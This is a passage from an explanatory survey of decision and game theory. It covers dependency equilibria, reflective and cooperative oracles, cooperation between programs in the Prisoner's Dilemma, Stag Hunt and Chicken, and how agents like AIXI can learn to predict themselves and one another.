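Defecting brings Ann 1 more whatever Bob does, while Bob's cooperation is worth 2 to her. She is therefore indifferent when cooperating raises the probability that Bob cooperates by exactly 1/2. Here it raises the probability from 49 to 99 percent. Spohn gives a formula for all the equilibria of this kind in which the players are equally likely to cooperate, and these are some of them:

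| Both cooperate | Only Ann defects | Only Bob defects | Both defect | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0102 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.9702 | 1.02 |
| 0.3750 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 | 0.3750 | 1.50 |
| 0.9696 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0104 | 1.98 |
| 0.9970 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 2.00 |

If we continue down the table, the three small probabilities shrink to zero together and the players become certain to cooperate, whereas continuing upwards makes them certain to defect. COEDT permits both limits. Mutual defection doesn't need a special correlation, because defecting is better throughout when the players' mistakes are independent.

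There is also a family of unequal equilibria. In the most extreme one, both cooperate, both defect, or only Bob defects, each with probability 1/3. Ann's expected payoff is 1 and Bob's is 2. The imbalance cannot be larger, because 1 is Ann's security level.

### Chicken and Stag Hunt

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves gets 4 whatever the other does, and a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. Both drivers are indifferent between swerving and going straight if, whenever one goes straight, the other swerves with probability 4/5. If they crash with probability m, each outcome in which only one goes straight then has probability 4m, and both swerve with probability 1 − 9m. This gives a line of equilibria in which m ranges from 0 to 1/9, and both drivers expect 4 in all of them. In two other equilibria, one driver is certain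 to go straight and the other is certain to swerve.

The drivers could do slightly better if each independently went straight 10 percent of the time. Each would then expect 0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.09 × 5 = 4.05, the most that two drivers can get by independently following the same rule. But this is not an equilibrium, because going straight would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so both drivers would go straight every time.

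A fair coin toss to decide who goes straight would give each driver 4.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, since a driver who has to swerve knows that the other is going straight. But COEDT agents can't use it. An evidential driver treats going straight as a sign of having won the toss, which is worth 5, and swerving as a sign of having lost, which is worth 4. The oracle therefore has to tell both drivers to go straight.

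In other versions of Chicken, the evidential players do better. In Spohn's version, both players get 6 if both give way and 0 if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 7 and the other gets 2. The best equal payoff is 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium, 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and 6 in a dependency equilibrium. Both players can be certain to give way because, in the rare cases where one of them fights, the other often does too.

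In this version of Stag Hunt, hunting hare gives a hunter 1 whatever the other does, and hunting stag gives 2 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. The fully mixed equilibria are those in which, given that either hunter hunts stag, the other does too with probability 1/2. Both hunters expect 1 in all of them. Both hunting stag is also an equilibrium, but it is isolated because close to it hunting stag is worth nearly 2 and hunting hare is worth 1, so neither hunter is indifferent.

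Isolated equilibria make it hard to define equilibrium well when some outcomes have probability zero. The replacement definition proposed after the 2015 workshop would exclude the successful stag hunt, because no fully mixed equilibria converge to it. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency Equilibria*, consider a similar condition, which requires all of a player's actions to have the same value in the limit. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) points out that some Nash equilibria no longer count as dependency equilibria under this condition.

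Portakal and Windisch therefore also allow sequences in which the "probabilities" can be negative or even complex numbers. This restores the Nash equilibria in typical games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it also allows the outcome where one player cooperates for certain and the other defects. This gives the cooperator less than their security level, which Spohn's definition rules out.

An outcome that never happens can also support a fair outcome. In a small version of the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes to split $4 either 3 to 1 in their own favour or 2 to 2, and the other accepts or rejects. If the proposal is rejected, both get nothing. The unfair split is the only Nash equilibrium in the version that Spohn and colleagues study, but the fair split is a dependency equilibrium if an unfair proposal would be strong evidence of rejection. This rejection has probability zero, so it works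 like the irrational threats that can trap a COEDT agent making several choices. When more splits are possible, every one of them is a dependency equilibrium, so fairness has no special status.

### Where does the correlation come from?

A dependency equilibrium can look as if each player's choice caused the other's. For this reason, Spohn dismissed these equilibria as nonsense when he first thought of them in 1982. By 2003, he had concluded that the choices could instead have a common cause. For example, the two players in a prisoner's dilemma may have committed crimes together for years and shaped each other's beliefs and desires. Their choices come from those beliefs and desires, so the choices can be correlated even though neither affects the other.

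Some economists call it "magical thinking" to believe that one's own choice leads an opponent to choose the same way. Spohn and colleagues reply that their players don't believe this, and that inferring influence from correlation is a fallacy.

The tickle defence raises a more serious difficulty, because a prisoner who knows their own beliefs and desires would learn nothing more about their partner from their own choice. Spohn and colleagues answer by comparing whole states of mind. A fixed rule of rationality determines which choice each state of mind leads to, and a pattern of states is in equilibrium if no state that occurs has a lower conditional expected utility than another state the player could be in. This explains why a player would not object to a cooperative pattern, but it is less helpful to a prisoner who already knows their state of mind and now has to act.

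Spohn and colleagues also prove that if the players all know the joint distribution and know that everyone is rational, the distribution must be a dependency equilibrium. They call the theorem trivial. It does not explain why the players' choices are correlated, because it assumes that the players agree on the correlation from the start. Deliberation may even remove the correlation. In models like Skyrms's, players adjust the probabilities of their own and each other's actions separately, which can gradually remove a belief that the actions are correlated.

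For COEDT agents, the shared table is a real common cause of their actions, so two players who run the same program always act alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1 under every fully mixed COD, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. But if their programs differ in some irrelevant detail, they send different queries, and the oracle can answer these independently or almost always alike. The correlation then depends on the COD, not on how similar the programs are, so the theory permits cooperation between merely similar agents but doesn't justify it as it does for exact copies.

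*Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* assumes the correlation rather than deriving it. Each player assumes that if they slightly raise their own probability of cooperating, the other's will rise by some fraction of that amount. With the payoffs used here, a player expects to gain from raising it if the fraction is above 1/2, the same figure as before. If both players always assume a fraction above 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty.

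These assumptions need not be true. In another example from the post, the fraction is 1 − (x − y)² for Ann and 1 − |x − y| for Bob, where x and y are their probabilities of cooperating. In one of the three equilibria, Ann cooperates with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Bob always defects. Ann expects only about 0.29, although she could get 1 by defecting. She keeps cooperating because she believes that Bob would become more cooperative if she did, and the definition does not require this belief to be true.

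A dependency equilibrium prevents this by requiring the players' conditional beliefs to come from one joint distribution that also describes their behaviour. However, this tests only their beliefs about actions they sometimes take. If Ann and Bob are both certain to defect because each thinks their choices are independent, they never learn whether one player's cooperation would have been evidence that the other would cooperate too.

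## How could one equilibrium be selected from many?

Two causal agents who play the Stag Hunt with a shared reflective oracle may both hunt stag or both hunt hare, depending on the oracle. If they hunt hare, each gets 1 instead of 2, even though all the oracle's answers are correct.

The definition of a reflective oracle contains no rule for selecting an equilibrium, although Wyeth and colleagues write that an oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about one another. Leike and colleagues approximate an oracle with a program whose choice of fixed point depends partly on the order in which it tries candidates, and that order is unrelated to the players' payoffs.

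We could improve on this by writing the agents' programs so that bad answers are no longer correct, or by keeping the programs and adding a condition on the oracle.

### Asking what a different answer would bring

Taylor tried to define an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy in advance. The causal agent's program A sends the query (E, 1/2) and takes the action given by the answer. Every copy of A depends on the same entry in the oracle's table, and so does a predictor that sends the same query. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing this entry. Taylor's version of E compares the two possibilities:

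1. Change the oracle so that it always answers 1 to (E, 1/2), and leave all its other answers alone. Simulate the whole world with the changed oracle and find the utility u₁.
2. Do the same with the answer 0 and find the utility u₀.
3. Output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

In Newcomb's problem, if the oracle answers 1, the agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000. If the oracle answers 0, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. When utility is scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, E outputs 1 with a probability of about 0.001, so a reflective oracle must answer 0. Two copies of the agent cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same reason. The agent also takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, because it never divides by the probability of an action.

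However, the changed oracle is usually no longer reflective, so its other answers don't adjust to the change. Suppose the predictor sends the query (A, 1/2) instead of (E, 1/2). This should make no difference, because A outputs the oracle's answer about E. But Taylor's agent changes only the answer about E, so the prediction is the same in both simulations and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. The agent also defects against a program that is logically equivalent to its own but written slightly differently.

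Taylor therefore wanted a changed oracle that gives the required answer, is reflective, and otherwise stays close to the original. Such an oracle may not exist. If a machine M always outputs 1, for example, no reflective oracle can answer 0 to (M, 1/2).

The theorem by Fallenstein and colleagues partly solves this problem by letting us fix some of the oracle's answers in advance and correct all the others. We can set the answer about E to 1 and correct the rest of the table. The oracle may then be wrong about E, but it is right about A, so a predictor that asks about A now correctly predicts the agent's choice.

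This still doesn't give the agent a usable rule. A machine with access to one oracle can imitate an oracle that differs from it in a single entry, but it has no general way to consult one that may differ everywhere. There may also be several corrected oracles. Some may change the behavior of a machine unrelated to the agent, such as one that outputs whatever the oracle predicts for it, and the agent would then attribute that change to its own choice. Taylor hoped that a suitable choice of E would guarantee a good oracle, and compared the difficulty to the problem that playing chicken solves for proof-searching agents.

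### Programs that make bad answers wrong

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for programs that do better than a Nash equilibrium with any reflective oracle. Let x be the probability that such a program cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and y the probability that its opponent does. With the payoffs used earlier, the program expects 1 − x + 2y and the opponent expects 1 − y + 2x. If both raise their probability of cooperating by the same small amount, both payoffs rise by that amount. Armstrong's program works as follows:

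1. Query the oracle at many thresholds to find x and y to within a tiny error δ.
2. Look for a small change in both players' strategies that would make both better off, whatever the exact values of x and y within that error.
3. If there is one, play this program's part of the change with probability ε, which is small but much larger than δ. Otherwise, play according to the estimate of x.
4. If there is no such change, play according to the estimate of x.

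Suppose the oracle reports that two copies of this program each cooperate with probability 0.4. Both programs calculate that more cooperation would help both of them, so each cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6ε. This is too far from 0.4 for the report to be correct. A report can be correct only if it leaves no room for a joint improvement, which means that at least one player is almost certain to cooperate. Mutual defection, the only equilibrium for causal agents, is no longer consistent.

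The program is easy to exploit. If its opponent always defects, the only outcome with no possible joint improvement is the one where the program always cooperates and gets 0. Armstrong's next version first checks whether its expected payoff is certain to be below 1, the amount it can guarantee by defecting, and defects if so. Two copies still reach an outcome with no possible joint improvement, because their expected payoffs can't both be below 1. If they cooperate with probabilities x and y, that would require both x > 2y and y > 2x. But the outcome may be lopsided. For example, one copy may always cooperate and get 1, while the other cooperates half the time and gets 2.5.

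Raising the minimum from 1 to 1.5 to try to get a larger share makes mutual defection consistent again, because both players expect 1, which is below the minimum, so both defect. Armstrong instead gives each program a set of acceptable outcomes that includes mutual defection but excludes outcomes that favour the opponent too much. Two programs can cooperate if their sets overlap enough, but they both defect if both insist on the larger share. Armstrong concludes that doing better against some opponents seems to mean doing worse against others.

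In the Stag Hunt, the program can get stuck hunting hare because it considers only small changes. When both players hunt hare, slightly raising both their probabilities of hunting stag makes both worse off. Small joint increases help only once the two probabilities add up to more than 1/2. A program could be written to always raise its own probability to just over 1/4, and two copies of it would then end up hunting stag. To get an opponent that makes only small joint improvements to hunt stag, the program would have to raise its own probability to just over 1/2. It would then lose half its payoff against an opponent that always hunts hare.

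Choosing independently also limits the payoffs the players can reach. Suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 6 instead of 3. If both players cooperate independently with the same probability, each can expect at most 7/3, by cooperating two-thirds of the time. If they tossed a coin to decide who defects, each would expect 3. Armstrong therefore describes another program for players who both see a random signal before they act. If some combination of actions would improve on their joint behavior, the program switches to its part of that combination for a small share of the signal's values.

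For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Taylor pointed out a simpler program called NicerBot. It cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise queries the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. If two copies play each other and cooperate with probabilities x and y, then x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x. The only solution is x = y = 1, so the copies cooperate whichever reflective oracle they use. Without the ε, any x equal to y would be a solution. Against an opponent that always defects, NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, so it loses only ε on average.

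Programs can achieve something similar without an oracle if they can read each other's source code. In *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) interviews Caspar Oesterheld, who studies the Nash equilibria of such programs. Early proposals used a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so an extra space in one program would make both defect. Oesterheld designed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move, much like NicerBot.

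Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalize this program in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024). They prove a full folk theorem for programs that share a source of randomness, which roughly means any outcome better for each player than what the others can force on them is an equilibrium. Programs without shared randomness can reach fewer outcomes in equilibrium. The theorem makes cooperation possible but also adds equilibria, so it does not solve the selection problem. Oesterheld tells Filan that researchers want equilibria that are Pareto optimal and robust to small changes in the programs, but usually leave robustness as an intuitive idea.

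### Cooperative oracles

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017), a series of posts based on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes selecting a better oracle instead. Each machine has a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that is Pareto optimal, in a suitable sense, for the machines' utilities. The machines still follow their code, and Pareto optimality only determines which answer the oracle gives when several would be correct.

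For example, suppose two players each cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is consistent, and a cooperative oracle picks the equilibrium where both cooperate with probability 1. It would also make two causal agents hunt stag in the Stag Hunt, but it can't make them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is their only consistent outcome there.

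The same condition would lead the evidential agent to take the ten in the five-and-ten problem, provided the machines it uses to compare the bills have no preferences of their own. A cooperative oracle would then select this equilibrium because the ten gives the agent more utility.

The idea came from a search for an agent that, unlike NicerBot, never loses even ε. The second post in *Cooperative Oracles* describes each player by a "fair set", the outcomes in which the player does not feel exploited. An outcome gives each player a probability distribution over their actions. The fair set must consist of the outcomes in which the player's own distribution is an acceptable response to the outcome, and the acceptable responses must meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

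The theorem then guarantees at least one outcome that is in every player's fair set. These outcomes form a compact set, so we can find a Pareto optimal one by keeping those that are best for player 1, then the ones among those that are best for player 2, and so on.

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 1 accepts any outcome where x is at most y, and player 2 accepts any outcome where y is at most x. Both players accept an outcome only when x = y, and the only such outcome that is Pareto optimal is full cooperation.

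The players can disagree about what is fair without losing all the gains from cooperation. Suppose each thinks it would be fair for it to cooperate with probability 0.9 while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 and the other 1.8. If a player gets less than 2.1, it will let the other have at most 1.8 minus a tenth of the shortfall. In the best outcome that both accept, each cooperates with probability 23/30 and gets about 1.77. Each would get 2 if both always cooperated, and 1 if the disagreement led both to defect. The post formalizes Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an agent should cooperate with others who disagree with it about what is fair, but never so much that they gain by demanding more.

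### A third player with the opposite utility

Ordinary Pareto optimality can't select an equilibrium when it is applied to all machines at once. Suppose we add a third player to the Prisoner's Dilemma who makes no choices and whose utility is minus the sum of the prisoners' utilities. Any change that helps both prisoners hurts the third player, so every outcome is Pareto optimal, including mutual defection. The same problem arises across all machines, because every possible utility function belongs to some machine and its negative belongs to another, so the condition rules out nothing.

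The third post in *Cooperative Oracles* deals with this by recording who depends on whom. A player depends on itself, on every player whose actions can affect its utility or fair set, and on everyone those players depend on. The two prisoners depend on each other, and the third player depends on both, but neither prisoner depends on the third player.

A change from one outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player i if:

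- i's utility rises.
- No player that i depends on loses utility.
- Only players that depend on i change their actions.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no other outcome that all the players accept is such an improvement for any player. Suppose two prisoners who copy each other both cooperate half the time, and a third player loses if they cooperate more. A move to full cooperation is an improvement for player 1. It also helps player 2, and the third player's loss doesn't count because player 1 doesn't depend on the third player. A move towards defection isn't an improvement for the third player, because it would hurt players that the third player depends on.

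With finitely many players, a stratified Pareto optimum always exists. To construct one, we first pick a Pareto optimal outcome for a group of players who depend only on one another. We then fix their actions and do the same for the next group, and so on. In the example, we settle the prisoners' outcome before we consider the third player.

### Endless chains of players

This method needs a starting point, which an infinite set of players may not have. The post gives an example with one player for every integer. Each player i chooses a probability rᵢ, which is also its utility. Player i accepts only half the previous player's probability if that probability is above zero, and accepts anything if it is zero. So either everyone chooses zero, or some player is the first to choose a positive probability and each later player chooses half as much as the one before.

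| Player | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain starts at player 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chain starts at player −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Chain starts at player −2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Moving from the first row to the second is a stratified improvement for player −1. This move hurts player 0, but player −1 doesn't depend on player 0. Moving to the third row is an improvement for player −2. There is always an earlier player who could start the chain, so no outcome is optimal for everyone.

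The post therefore weakens the condition. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if it is stratified Pareto optimal for that player or a limit of outcomes that are. This replaces each player's set of optimal outcomes with its closure, because the existence proof needs closed sets. For any finite group of players, the outcomes that are almost optimal for all of them form a non-empty compact set. Any finite number of these sets have an outcome in common, so by compactness some outcome is almost optimal for every player.

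In the example, this common outcome is that everyone chooses zero. As we start the chain at earlier and earlier players, any given player's probability shrinks towards zero. Each of these outcomes is optimal for every player after the start of the chain, because that player has to choose half of the previous player's number.

The post argues that this weaker condition is "the most you could hope for", because the players respond only to continuous information about one another. An alternative should therefore count as an improvement only if it remains one after small changes to the outcome. But the only outcome that meets the condition here is the all-zero one, which gives every player the lowest possible utility. This problem doesn't arise if every chain of dependency ends.

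### From outcomes to oracles

These proofs concern outcomes of games. Garrabrant planned another post to define cooperative oracles and prove that they exist, but stopped when a coauthor began writing a paper. When a reader later asked about the paper, Garrabrant pointed to work by a forum author called Diffractor, who sketched a proof that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. Diffractor also stated that the oracle can be fully stratified Pareto optimal for all finite groups of players whose chains of dependency end. This covers any ordinary game with finitely many players.

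This leaves open whether every good outcome of a game comes from some oracle. For causal agents, every Nash equilibrium does. For other players, *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* describes an obstacle. The proofs about outcomes assume that each player's set of acceptable responses is convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable responses is also acceptable. A real program's responses could vary because the program never stops and its output can be completed in different ways, but the post describes this as unrealistic for a player choosing a move. They could also vary because the oracle is free to randomize at a threshold, but the resulting set of responses may not be convex.

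In the post's example, player A flips a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B asks again and makes move 1 if the new answer is 1 or move 2 if it is 0. The oracle may answer 1 with any probability z, so B makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities z², z(1 − z) and 1 − z.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
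| z = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| z = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal mixture of these two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| z = √0.625, or about 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

The agent makes move 1 with probability 62.5 percent only if z is about 0.79, but that value gives the wrong probabilities for the other moves, so no oracle produces the mixture. The causal agent with two actions avoids this problem because it sends only one query, so it can take action 1 with any probability when its actions are tied.

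The post's translation of good outcomes into oracles depends on assuming that each player's strategy is a single response that varies continuously with the other players' strategies. In Matching Pennies, a player would then have to switch very quickly from always heads to always tails when the opponent's probability of heads is near 1/2, instead of accepting any mixture at exactly 1/2. The post describes this assumption as by far the most unrealistic, but says that dropping it seems to require a better account of where convex sets of responses come from.

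### Letting the players do the selecting

*Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure in which the players narrow down the outcomes themselves, an idea that the post's author credits to others at MIRI. The procedure divides the set of outcomes into small cells. A player rules out a cell if its strategy would never respond to a point in the cell by playing its own part of that point. Each player ranks the cells by its own utility at their midpoints. If its own utility is the same in two cells and one is a Pareto improvement on the other, it ranks that one higher. The players then proceed in rounds:

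1. A random number generator gives each player some of the cells already ruled out, which that player must now keep ruled out.
2. Each player may change its strategy, as long as it still meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.
3. A player may rule out further cells only in order, starting with the remaining cell that it likes least.
4. If some player can't meet its obligations, or nobody can rule out anything more, the generator makes a new assignment. The procedure ends when one cell is left.

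The players' final strategies have a fixed point, and it must lie in the last cell because they have ruled out all the others. This cell is also Pareto optimal among the cells. If another cell were a Pareto improvement on the last one, every player would have ranked that cell higher, so nobody could have ruled it out first.

We can follow the procedure in the Prisoner's Dilemma with only four cells. Call a probability of cooperating low if it is below 1/2 and high if it is above, and use the midpoints 1/4 and 3/4:

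| | Player 2 low | Player 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 low | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| Player 1 high | 0.75, 2.25 | 1.75, 1.75 |

Player 1 first rules out the cell where only player 1 is high, and player 2 rules out the cell where only player 2 is high. Two cells remain, and the one where both are low is both players' least favorite. But player 1 can't rule out both that cell and the one where only player 1 is high, because it must be either high or low when player 2 is low.

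A new assignment solves this by giving player 2 the cell where only player 1 is high. Player 2 rules out that cell by being high whenever player 1 is. Player 1 can then be high in every case, which rules out both cells where it is low and leaves only the cell where both are high. With smaller cells, the players end up closer to full cooperation.

The procedure can always continue with a suitable assignment, because any two remaining cells differ in at least one player's part. Some player can therefore rule out its least favourite cell by moving towards its own part of another cell, which stays open as a backup. Every cell already ruled out differs from the backup in some player's part, and the generator can assign the ruled-out cell to that player.

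A commenter found a flaw in the use of midpoints. Suppose one midpoint gives three players 2, 2 and 3, and another gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The second isn't a Pareto improvement because the third player gets slightly less, so the procedure may end at the first. But an outcome very close to the second midpoint may give 100, 100 and 3. Making the cells smaller doesn't necessarily fix this.

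The author responded with a weaker guarantee, that no other outcome makes every player better off by more than a small amount. This would also remove the need to break ties in the other players' favour, a rule that the commenter thought a more general decision theory was unlikely to imply. But the weaker guarantee permits the result of 2, 2 and 3 in this example, although two players could have had 100 without making the third worse off.

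### Remaining objections

Cooperative oracles treat any dependence, however small, as full dependence. A commenter on the third post in *Cooperative Oracles* gives an example in which the third player must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to one of the prisoners and chooses which one. Both prisoners then depend on the third player, so a change that benefits them counts as an improvement only if it doesn't make the third player worse off. Since the third player's utility is still minus the sum of theirs, every outcome where the prisoners cooperate equally often is stratified Pareto optimal again. The author agreed with the objection and had no solution.

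One suggestion in the comments is to measure dependence by how much one player's actions can change another's utility. The prisoners' dependence on the third player would then be only 10⁻¹⁰, but we would still have to decide how much dependence counts. Another suggestion is to require that no group of players can guarantee itself a better outcome, whatever the others do. The two prisoners can guarantee each other at least 2 by cooperating, so this would exclude all the worse outcomes. But in some games no outcome meets the requirement. For example, if any two of three players can take a dollar and divide it between them, some pair can always improve on a proposed division.

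Garrabrant also calls the definition of dependency "clunky" because it is based on a program's code. One algorithm depends on another if it queries the oracle about the other's output, even if the answer doesn't affect what the first algorithm does. An irrelevant query about a hostile machine could therefore let that machine's preferences influence the outcome.

Even with a perfect definition of dependency, there may be several Pareto optima that favor different players. When two causal agents play Chicken, the condition excludes the equilibrium where both choose at random, but it leaves the two where one driver goes straight and the other swerves. The second post in *Cooperative Oracles* gives another example, in which player 1 accepts any outcome where it cooperates no more often than player 2, and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 may then cooperate with any probability x, for payoffs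 of 3 − x to player 1 and 2x to player 2. All of these outcomes are Pareto optimal, and the post says to choose one arbitrarily.

The players' choice of program also determines which outcomes the oracle can select. Suppose player A copies player B's probability of cooperating, while B cooperates slightly less often than A whenever it can. Each reduction leads to another, so the only consistent outcome is mutual defection, and no cooperative oracle can prevent it. Garrabrant considers it an advantage that each player only has to specify what it considers fair, but says that how to define this is "still wide open".

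It is also unclear who would select the equilibrium. The existence proofs show that a good oracle is possible, but they don't explain why all the players would use it. Distributed cooperation leaves the selection to the players, but they must see each other's strategies, receive their assignments from the same generator and follow the same rules. Players who can talk beforehand could agree to all of this. Oesterheld makes a similar point in conversation with Filan about programs that cooperate only with exact copies. Two people who can talk can agree to submit the same program, but this is much harder for people who write their programs independently and at different times.

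## Can an agent learn to predict itself well enough to decide?

Every oracle agent discussed so far starts with a correct model of its world, including the programs of every agent in it. A more realistic agent has to learn about its world, including its own future behavior, from experience. A reflective oracle lets such an agent include itself among its hypotheses. Its forecasts of what it experiences then become accurate, but its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever.

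### Why AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that output such sequences. A program n bits long starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses count for more. The method predicts the next bit by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions. After each bit, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the programs that predicted it well.

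Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI uses a similar mixture to choose actions. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and produce its percepts as output. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why Solomonoff induction cannot predict itself. It needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on programs that run forever without producing the next bit. Its hypotheses lack such an oracle, and a machine with a halting oracle cannot predict other machines that have one. For the same reason, AIXI cannot accurately model an opponent that also runs AIXI.

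AIXI can plan without predicting its own actions because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that treats its actions like percepts and predicts both with Solomonoff induction. This variant can fail to learn even a very simple environment that returns the agent's last action as its percept. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match the action. These sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose one. But the agent's choices may be uncomputable too, so the usual guarantees for Solomonoff induction don't apply.

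### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met the same difficulty when they asked whether players can learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that players of a repeated game learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player initially assigns a probability above zero to the strategies the others actually use. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategies in the class they face.

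Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who is unsure which of these strategies it faces has a best response in the same class. But Leike and colleagues note that if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the class.

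Their solution is the class of all strategies that a machine can compute with a given reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy. It also has to include the mixture that a player uses to predict the others and the player's best response to that mixture.

The mixture is difficult because its forecast of the next action is a ratio. The numerator is the weighted probability of the history with that action added, and the denominator is the weighted probability of the history so far. If the weights are 2⁻ⁿ as in Solomonoff induction, a machine may be able to approximate these sums only from below, which gives no bound on their ratio. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine that reads its own code and uses the oracle to find the completed probability it assigned to the history so far, which it then uses as the denominator. The ratio can then be approximated from below,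 which is enough to draw an action with the right probability. The definition is not circular because the machine needs only its own forecasts for shorter histories.

The best response is easier, because the player can compare actions by querying the oracle, as the causal agent did.

Wyeth and colleagues can then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose the players know the game, which is computable and repeats the same round forever, and they see one another's actions. Suppose also that each player predicts the others with the mixture and plays a best response. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, from some time on they play ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy. "ε-like" means roughly that, with high probability, the forecasts from the players' actual strategies are close to those from the equilibrium.

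In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually choose heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximizes expected utility never has to randomize. The economist John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet all of a list of natural conditions in such games. One condition is that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic strategy that takes only actions that have at least some fixed probability under the random strategy.

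The oracle's class violates this condition. With all machines listed as T₁, T₂, T₃, …, a contrary strategy can ask the oracle in round t what Tₜ would do and then do the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some Tₜ, so in round t it takes an action to which the contrary strategy gives probability zero.

### Learning a game nobody has explained

Players who also have to learn the rules of the game may never reach an equilibrium, even though their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give the example of a "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent almost certain that it will receive zero reward forever if it ever departs from a particular policy.

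In one example, two players play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always choosing heads. The second could win every round by doing the opposite of the first. But each player's prior makes any change look disastrous, and as long as neither changes, neither gets evidence against that belief.

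The players do converge if they explore enough. One suitable method is Thompson sampling (Thompson, 1933), in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if, in every environment in the class, the expected gap between its value and the best possible value from the current history goes to zero. A policy is an ε-best response if its value is within ε of the best possible against the other players. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player in an oracle-computable game uses an oracle-computable policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, then for every ε > 0 and every player, the probability that the player's policy is an ε-best response converges to 1. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, and with a limit-computable oracle it gives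 limit-computable policies that have this convergence property in every computable game.

These learners generally don't reach a subgame perfect equilibrium, unlike players who know the game and one another's strategies. Leike and colleagues point out that a learner can't find out about parts of the game it never visits.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

Reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, or rOSI, applies the same construction to sequences of bits. Its hypotheses are the completed probability distributions of all machines that use one reflective oracle O. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest description of a hypothesis ν. Kusum defines a predictor ξ that is itself in the class and meets this condition for every hypothesis ν and every finite history h:

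ξ(h) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(h)

Suppose a hypothesis with a 100-bit description gives every bit of the actual sequence probability 1. Then ξ gives the sequence so far a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence gets. Each time ξ gives the correct next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability it gives the whole sequence falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times.

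Kusum extends this guarantee to incomplete models, which restrict some of the bits and leave the rest open. For example, a model might require every even bit to repeat the bit before it and allow any odd bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule if the odd bits are chosen to defeat it. This causes the failure that Wyeth and Hutter describe. Chiang and Wyeth, in *Sleeping experts in the reflective Solomonoff prior*, had already argued that rOSI makes better use of predictors that forecast only sometimes.

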